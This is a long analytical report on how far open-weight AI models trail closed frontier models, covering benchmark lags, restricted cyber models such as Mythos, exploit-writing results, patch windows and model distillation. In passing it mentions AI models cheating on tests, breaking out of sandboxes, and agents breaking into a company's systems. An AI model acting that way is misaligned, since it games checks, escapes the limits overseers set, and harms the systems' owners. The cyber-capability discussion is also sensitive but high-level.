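Small differences in score can also change the lag by months. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had an ECI score of 149.94, just short of GPT-5's 150.00. If a model must beat GPT-5's score to count as having caught up, GLM-5.1 was 255 days behind on 19 April, because GPT-5 had passed that score the previous August. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and scored only 1.7 points higher than GLM-5.1, but that put it above GPT-5. The next closed model above it was Gemini 3 Pro, from November, so the lag fell overnight from more than eight months to five, although no user would have noticed such a small change in what open models could do.

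A gap of 8 ECI points can correspond to a lag of four months, although Epoch AI has estimated that the closed frontier gains about 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take more than six months. One possible explanation is that the frontier rises unevenly. If a big closed release has just widened the gap in points, the lag in time could still be short.

The published scores allow a rough test of this idea. On 27 January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 trailed the best closed model by 6.0 points, which is 4.8 months if progress is treated as smooth and 5.7 months if counted back along the actual releases. For GLM-5.1 on 19 April, the lag was 6.2 months by the smooth measure and 8.4 by actual releases. For Kimi K2.6, the two figures were 4.9 and 5.0 months on the day of its release, and 6.2 and 6.3 months on 28 May. Counting by actual releases never shortens the lag and lengthens it considerably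 on two of the four dates, so the steps between releases don't explain the four months.

The estimated lag depends on how ties are counted. Epoch AI reports that the average would have been six months if an open model had needed a higher score than the closed model it was catching up to. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a confidence interval of 148 to 159, which overlaps with those of many closed models. If it counted as tied with every closed model up to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the lag on 28 May would be 112 days, or 3.7 months, instead of 6.3, because the closed frontier passed that level on 5 February 2026.

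Six months is the better central estimate for that period. Under the 5 percent rule, an open model can lose to a closed one in 94 draws out of 100 and still count as its equal. The rule is a sensible way to avoid claiming a lead that might be noise, but it lowers the estimated lag whenever the scores are uncertain. The October 2025 estimate of 3.5 months has the same bias. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, presents Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months as in line with Epoch AI's four. Without the 5 percent rule, the two estimates would be about a month and a half apart.

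Estimates of the lag also differ because they are measured on different days. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model is released, then grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Suppose open models trail by 64 days when they come out, and a new one takes the lead every 100 days. The lag then climbs from 64 to 164 days before each new release, averaging 114. Over a year, a club member's lead over the best free model is closer to that average than to the minimum, so release-day figures understate the premium.

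The result also depends on whose open models a state will use. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed the frontier by 93 days, and the best American one trailed by 177. With a four-month doubling time, the premium is 41 percent for a state that accepts Chinese weights and 64 percent for one that refuses them.

### Public and private tests

Many benchmarks have public questions, often with public answers, and copies end up in the text that developers collect for training. A model may then score well because it has seen the questions, a problem known as contamination. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test without training on its questions, for instance by keeping whichever version scores highest. Keeping a test private makes both harder. These problems skew a comparison of open and closed models only if they raise one group's scores more than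 the other's. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models benefit more, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks.

The most direct evidence comes from an informal analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with questions that developers could not see. The analysis set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. About 110 crossings met its criteria. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

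The sample is small and some of the data are poor. Several older scores come from the models' developers, and few benchmarks have scores for every important model, so the analysts had to judge which crossings to trust. An AI model made most of the first judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them. Some of the supposedly private tests had also leaked to closed developers, which would make the lag on those tests look longer than it is. Still, the estimated lag on private tests is close to the eight months CAISI found using a different method and fresh test runs.

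In CAISI's detailed results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. It trailed by 34 points on PortBench, a held-out test of translating software between programming languages; by 33 on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; and by 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of difficult hacking challenges. The only two held-out tests of the nine are among these three, which is consistent with public benchmark questions having contaminated the model's training data. But CAISI built the hacking test from challenges on a university's platform and does not count it as held out, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. The DeepSeek model may just be weaker at the skills these three tests require.

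The gap on the Intelligence Index narrowed during 2026. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5, 54 to 60. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within 3 points of Claude Fable 5, and on 1 September Mozilla found the same 3-point gap between the best open model and the leader.

Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in version 4.3 of its index, replacing a coding test with a harder edition and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, in which models complete office workflows. In an announcement reproduced by The Code, the company said it was adding private test sets to prevent gaming. Private tasks or answers had carried 40 percent of the weight, and the new version raised that share. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3 scored 44 on the new version and Claude Fable 5.1 scored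 53. By the end of September, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Xiaomi reported 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best open model. The gap between the leading model and the best open one had grown from 3 points to about 12 in a month.

Contamination can explain only part of that increase. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were new models, so some of the gap reflects real progress at the closed frontier. Harder tests also spread scores out, so two models that score 95 and 97 on an easy test may score much further apart on a harder one, even if their abilities haven't changed. A point on the new index therefore isn't the same as a point on the old one, and the 12 points don't mean the lag became four times as long.

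### The case that the private tests exaggerate

Open models may do worse on private tests because of how evaluators run them. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and send the questions to an outside company that hosts the model and promises not to store them. These hosts sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which can lower its scores without any visible error. Closed models run on their developers' own systems and rarely have this problem. As the 17-benchmark analysis acknowledges, hosting faults could therefore explain some of the difference it found between public and private tests.

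CAISI's test setup is unlikely to explain its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then repeated DeepSeek's published test on GPQA Diamond and got the same score.

CAISI's choice of tests is easier to criticise. It weighted its five domains equally. The hacking challenges were the only cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 the only reasoning test, so each counted for 20 percent of the final score. PortBench counted for another 10 percent, so half the score came from the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst. CAISI also had to estimate the model's hacking result from a sample of the tasks.

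The other six tests suggest a much shorter lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, then less than three months old, on four of them and trailed it by 1 point on GPQA Diamond and 5 points on a software test. A conclusion based on CAISI's results from these six tests alone would be close to DeepSeek's own claims.

Those six tests are weaker evidence, though. GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent or more on four of them, which leaves almost no room for a better model to show its lead. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick the three hard ones to make DeepSeek look bad. The lag seems to depend on the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or three months behind on exam-style questions and much further behind on unfamiliar puzzles and long technical jobs. CAISI tested only one open model. Kimi K2.6 and a Xiaomi model ranked slightly above DeepSeek on the Intelligence Index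 that month, so the best open model may have been less than eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that open models can do well on new and difficult tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published a table of its results in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, the model scored 65.7 percent, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and Claude Fable 5.1 (57.9) and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also beat every closed model in the table on AutomationBench-AA, scoring 73.3 percent against 69.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. That test's 657 tasks come from a private set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so Moonshot could not have trained on them directly.

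The same table shows large deficits on other tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Kimi led Claude Opus 5.5 by about 2 points when the models could use tools. Without tools, it trailed by about 9 points on the full exam and by more than 21 on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version. HLE-Diamond is not private, so secret questions do not explain that deficit.

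Several tests in the table are internal to Moonshot, which suggests that the company supplied the results, and it has reason to select flattering ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks less favourably in Agent Arena, which scores models in real use by how often users confirm, praise, correct or complain about their work. Based on more than 17,500 sessions with the model, Agent Arena ranked it first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

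Mozilla's estimate is also some evidence that private tests don't always double the lag. Most of METR's tasks are not public, yet Mozilla's fit gives a lag of only 4.4 months. But the fit is rough, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

### What the range supports

For most of 2026, the evidence fits a lag of three to six months in general capability. The lower end applies to the best open model from any country, within about a month of its release. The upper end applies to the ECI without the tie rule, or to the best American open model. On private tests and long technical tasks, a lag of eight to ten months is plausible. At a four-month doubling time, the premium is 41 percent for a three-month lag, 65 percent for six months, and 82 percent for ten months. These percentages depend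 on all of the formula's assumptions, but the range is wide enough to matter even if the formula is only roughly right.

The lag will be longer for a state that can't run the largest models, because most of these comparisons assume enough hardware to host them. Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, although Tom's Hardware gives a minimum of eight of a more powerful type. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed. According to Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the September index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. A government could rent access from a hosting company, but it would lose some of the privacy and control that made open weights attractive.

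It's much harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on the Intelligence Index peaked near ten months in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was instead shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. The peak in one study and the low point in the other are only a month apart, so the choice of tests and models must account for much of the difference. Epoch AI did see a sudden improvement with R1, which came within 2 percentage points of the best closed model on a hard mathematics test. A month or two earlier, the best downloadable model had trailed by 29 points.

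Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from 3.5 months to four, but the new figure lies well inside the old one's confidence interval and was calculated differently, so the two figures don't show whether the lag has changed. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen to between four and seven, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

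A simpler check is how long well-known closed models kept their lead. GPT-4 stayed ahead of every open model for 14 to 16 months. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after 130 days. GPT-5 kept its lead on the ECI for about eight months, until Kimi K2.6 beat its score in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. These figures come from different indices, so they can't support a precise trend, but they suggest that GPT-4's long lead was exceptional and that the lag has since fluctuated without a clear direction.

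Extrapolating the recent declines in the lag would be risky. Dborin's *Prediction* used a plot of the lag on the Intelligence Index to forecast that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model scored 337 on the Progress Index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and trailed by about three months.

A club can't count on the longer estimates either. The state in the earlier example with net obligations of 30 units needs a lag of at least 2.1 months to join, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days, almost exactly that long. On the day Moonshot published the model's weights, the state would have had no clear reason to prefer the club, but a month later it would again have gained by joining.

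## Cyber capability, where the strongest models are already restricted

Anyone could buy access to nearly all the closed models in those comparisons. In cybersecurity, however, developers offer their strongest models only to users they select, much as an access club would. Cybersecurity is therefore the best available test of how long exclusive access lasts and what the first users can do before it ends.

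A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is code that uses it to make a computer do something its owner did not permit. Defenders want AI models that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a vulnerability is real and worth fixing. Attackers want the same models so they can break into computers.

### Who may use the strongest models

In December 2025, OpenAI invited security researchers to join a pilot of Cyber Trusted Access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex is its ‘most advanced agentic coding model yet’*. Anthropic went further in April 2026. It did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, but gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at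 writing exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access.

Anthropic first sent the model to about 150 organisations, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026) puts the number at around 200, including government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and reports that the programme covered more than 15 countries by June.

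In June, Anthropic began offering one model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards pass risky cyber requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. Anthropic gave it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, along with some biology researchers, and coordinated the release with US government agencies.

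Version 5.2 of both models followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two ways to get Mythos 5.2 for security work. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company had recently expanded. Claude Enterprise customers don't need to apply if they use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks their repair. In seven months, Anthropic had moved from inviting partners to accepting applications and offering access through a commercial product.

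OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), and it planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Before Astra, both companies already required organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls that approach permanent.

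At least two governments have had access through their testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in the spring and the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. CAISI, its American counterpart, ran Mythos Preview with some of Anthropic's safeguards switched off. The Indian Express' *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version* reports that governments are among the members of Project Glasswing, and that policymakers in India and elsewhere saw the model as a threat to energy and banking systems.

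These programmes exclude people as a club would, but on different conditions. The companies vet the organisation that applies, and no publicly described condition requires its government to regulate AI. The programmes show how long a restricted capability stays exclusive, but not whether states would accept safety commitments to get it.

### The lag before Mythos Preview

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was the institute's first public comparison of open and closed models. It covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the strongest open cyber model when they were released.

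AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, four months after they came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

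AISI also tested the models on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new.

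AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these results. Its earlier estimate of six to ten months came from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI places less weight on the network result because it has only a few test networks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. The test network also has no defenders who could notice the attack and respond. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

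The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. One Opus run on the range cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs help when only one attempt needs to succeed, as in searching a large body of code for flaws, but they help less if every run stalls at the same step.

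CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that month, had a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyber as Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. By this measure, restricting access had not made the cyber lag longer than the overall lag, but Opus 4.6 was on general sale, so open developers had not yet had to match a restricted model.

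A third estimate comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models also trailed by about 5.7 months. Under the earlier formula, this gives a rough access premium of 50 percent. With the same doubling time, AISI's lags of four and seven months would give premiums of 39 and 57 percent.

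Lyptus also found that a model's horizon depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the Lyptus growth rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress. If open models respond to extra tokens in the same way, a state with enough computing power could make up for much of the lag, although a state with frontier access could use more tokens too.

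These comparisons all measure open models against closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in capability in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and it warned that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the April jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a cyber version of Epoch's capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

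If open models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview in 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. But in June 2026, reports circulated that GLM-5.2 had already equalled Mythos at finding bugs. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the comparison centred on one kind of website flaw, and the independent test behind it pitted GLM-5.2 against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, and Claude Code scored between 32 and 37 percent.

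In CAISI's results from July, GLM-5.2 scored well below Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57. On a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 39 and 66.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer later that month. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

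Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. In April, GPT-5.5 had become only the second model to do so, in two runs out of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Measured by first success, Kimi K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5, though their average results were far apart. The first success may matter more to a defender than the average, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work.

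The strongest evidence of a match concerns GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent, less than 3 points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview and more than double the 24.4 percent Z.ai reported for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not change the base model, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, so the gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training.

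Anthropic then ran its own comparison, reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had succeeded on none.

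Z.ai's and Anthropic's results agree, though both companies have an interest in a high score for GLM-5.3. Z.ai wants customers, and Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker at carrying out complete attacks. Z.ai acknowledged that the model is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or whole operations. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran it through 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Even if GLM-5.3 had completed those three every time, it would have succeeded in only 23 percent of its runs. Epoch lists 29 percent for Mythos Preview on Irregular's benchmark, though the two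 sets of scenarios may not be identical.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often relied on memory when looking for flaws the company had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from its training, which could reveal the planted flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this contamination doesn't necessarily favour open models. It could also affect ExploitBench, which uses public code.

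| Test | Open-weight result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, CAISI | GLM-5.2: 21% | 57% |
| ExploitBench score, UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 32% | 57% (CAISI's earlier test) |
| ExploitBench score, Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54% | 57% (CAISI's earlier test) |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 |
| Multistage attacks, Irregular | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | 29% of runs |

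By the end of August, a little under five months after Project Glasswing began, an open-weight model had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for one piece of software. None of these results shows a match on complete attacks, and Mythos Preview's lead on these had lasted seven months by early November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a broader estimate from 16 October that GLM-5.3 was at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. That was before Mythos Preview existed if Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, or around the time of Mythos Preview's release if it counted back from October.

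Open models may not keep catching up with the strongest models in cyber capability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it published in November. On the company's own cyber test, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, though it still beat its predecessor. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the scores.

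Within weeks, Mythos Preview also had competition from another closed model, GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Epoch explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch rates the April version well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. But a state that wanted help with ordinary security work could find a substitute without waiting for an open model.

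By November, access to a more capable model was a smaller part of what Anthropic's programme offered. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of the flaws in one of the company's tests, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic rates the two models roughly equal on its other cyber evaluations, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so a vetted organisation mainly gains permission to use abilities that Anthropic blocks for other customers.

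Open-weight models are especially useful to customers who lack permission to use a restricted model. When an unverified customer asks Fable 5.2 for high-risk security work, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, even with some safeguards off. By Z.ai's figures, the same customer could get better results from a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, and nobody could block the request.

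### The preparation window

Restricting a model can be worthwhile even if open models catch up within months, because the flaws defenders repair in the meantime stay repaired once everyone else has a similar model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic planned for developers, software companies and governments to find and repair flaws before the users of later models found them. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for the same reason.

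Suppose a ministry with early access to the best closed model uses it to find 100 serious flaws in its own software, and its engineers can repair 20 a month. If open models trail by four months, the engineers will have repaired 80 of the flaws by the time attackers can download a model that finds them. If the lag is two months, they will have repaired 40. A ministry with the same flaws but no early access gets such a model only when the attackers do, so it starts its repairs with all 100 flaws still in place.

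In the best-documented case, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Jacobs reports that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by June.

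Not all of that was due to the model. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's own better methods of using them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The model's clearest advantage in defence may be that it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves engineers from investigating false ones.

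How long the benefit lasts depends on whether a program runs out of flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic in November that each round of work with a new Claude model had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also reported that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so the repairs from April had evidently not removed everything a later model could find. Each new model opens another preparation window, which makes a stream of models more valuable.

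Much of this benefit reaches states outside any club, because repairs to widely used software such as Firefox protect everyone who uses it. An access club could use the preparation window as an inducement only for software that a state runs by itself, such as a tax system or the controls of its power grid. A large head start may persuade a state to join, but the club can't take back repairs the state has already made, so they don't strengthen the threat of expulsion later.

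### Repairs that reach users too late

In October 2026, Epoch tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit security flaws after a fix was published but before it reached users. The model built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that these were all the releases between 17 September and 26 October, and that each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about $100,000.

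This result casts doubt on the value of the preparation window. Few programs had received as much attention from Mythos models as Firefox, but months of early access did not stop a freely available model from breaking it. Mozilla fixed one of the vulnerabilities involved on 27 October, after a warning from Epoch. The failed attack on Chrome suggests that some software is much harder to attack, although a stronger model might succeed.

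Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview, a closed model, could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, but the company could decide who used the model for that purpose. By October, anyone who had or could afford to rent the hardware to run GLM-5.3 had a similar ability.

Slow installation shortens the preparation window. If the ministry takes two months to install a repair across all its computers, only the 40 flaws it fixed in the first two months are closed everywhere when open models arrive after four months. If open models arrive after two months, no flaws are closed everywhere. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining hard part is deploying the fixes. A government could install repairs faster without joining any club, and if it is slow now, that might help as much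 as another month or two of exclusive access.

Open models can also help defenders who have no special access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week. A free model that arrives four months late may leave a hospital or a small ministry too little time to use it.

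## How distillation carries capability out of a closed model

Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote hacking challenges and collected the solutions from another American company's best model. How much capability a rival gains from a closed model's answers depends on what those answers contain and how good the rival's own model already is.

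### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer the accuracy of a large "teacher" network to a small "student" network that needed less computation to run. A trained network gives a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. A network that recognises a photo of a BMW might give a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student that copies these probabilities learns something about which objects look alike, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

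Such small probabilities barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a temperature, T. The network computes a raw score z for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for "car", 5 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the student can learn from all of them. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

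loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + w × H(correct answer, student at 1)

H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probabilities move away from the target. A higher temperature weakens the teacher's training signal by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate. The best results generally came from a small w, when the student learned mostly from the teacher and only a little from the correct labels.

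In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, so distillation closed about 90 percent of the difference. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number in the network, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

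A language model also computes a probability for every token it could write next, about 152,000 of them in the Qwen3 models. Anyone with the weights can read all of these probabilities, but a customer of a closed model normally gets only the chosen token. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists next-token probabilities among the things that an API hides.

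Some APIs reveal the probabilities of a few top candidates for the next token. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) tests what a distiller can do with them. Its teacher is a small Qwen model with extra training in school mathematics, which raised its score on a test called GSM8K from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. The student starts from the same model without the extra training, and the experiment measures how closely it matches the teacher's probabilities and how much of the 40.6-point gain it recovers. The two measures did not track each other, so a provider can't judge how much skill a copy has gained from how well it reproduces the original model's probabilities.

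### Training on the teacher's text

Most distillation of closed models uses only text. The distiller saves the teacher's answers to a set of questions and fine-tunes the student to make each token of those answers more probable. The text contains the tokens the teacher produced but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives, so the student learns less from each token than it would from the full probabilities.

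In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tested how much capability smaller models could gain from ChatGPT's output. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this output, much of which users had posted online. The models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of their answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before the training, and some did worse.

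Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on about 6,000 synthetic examples of questions about facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy on such questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Using a better base model helped far more than adding more ChatGPT answers. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from its original training than the open models had, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousandth the size of the original training data could not make up the difference.

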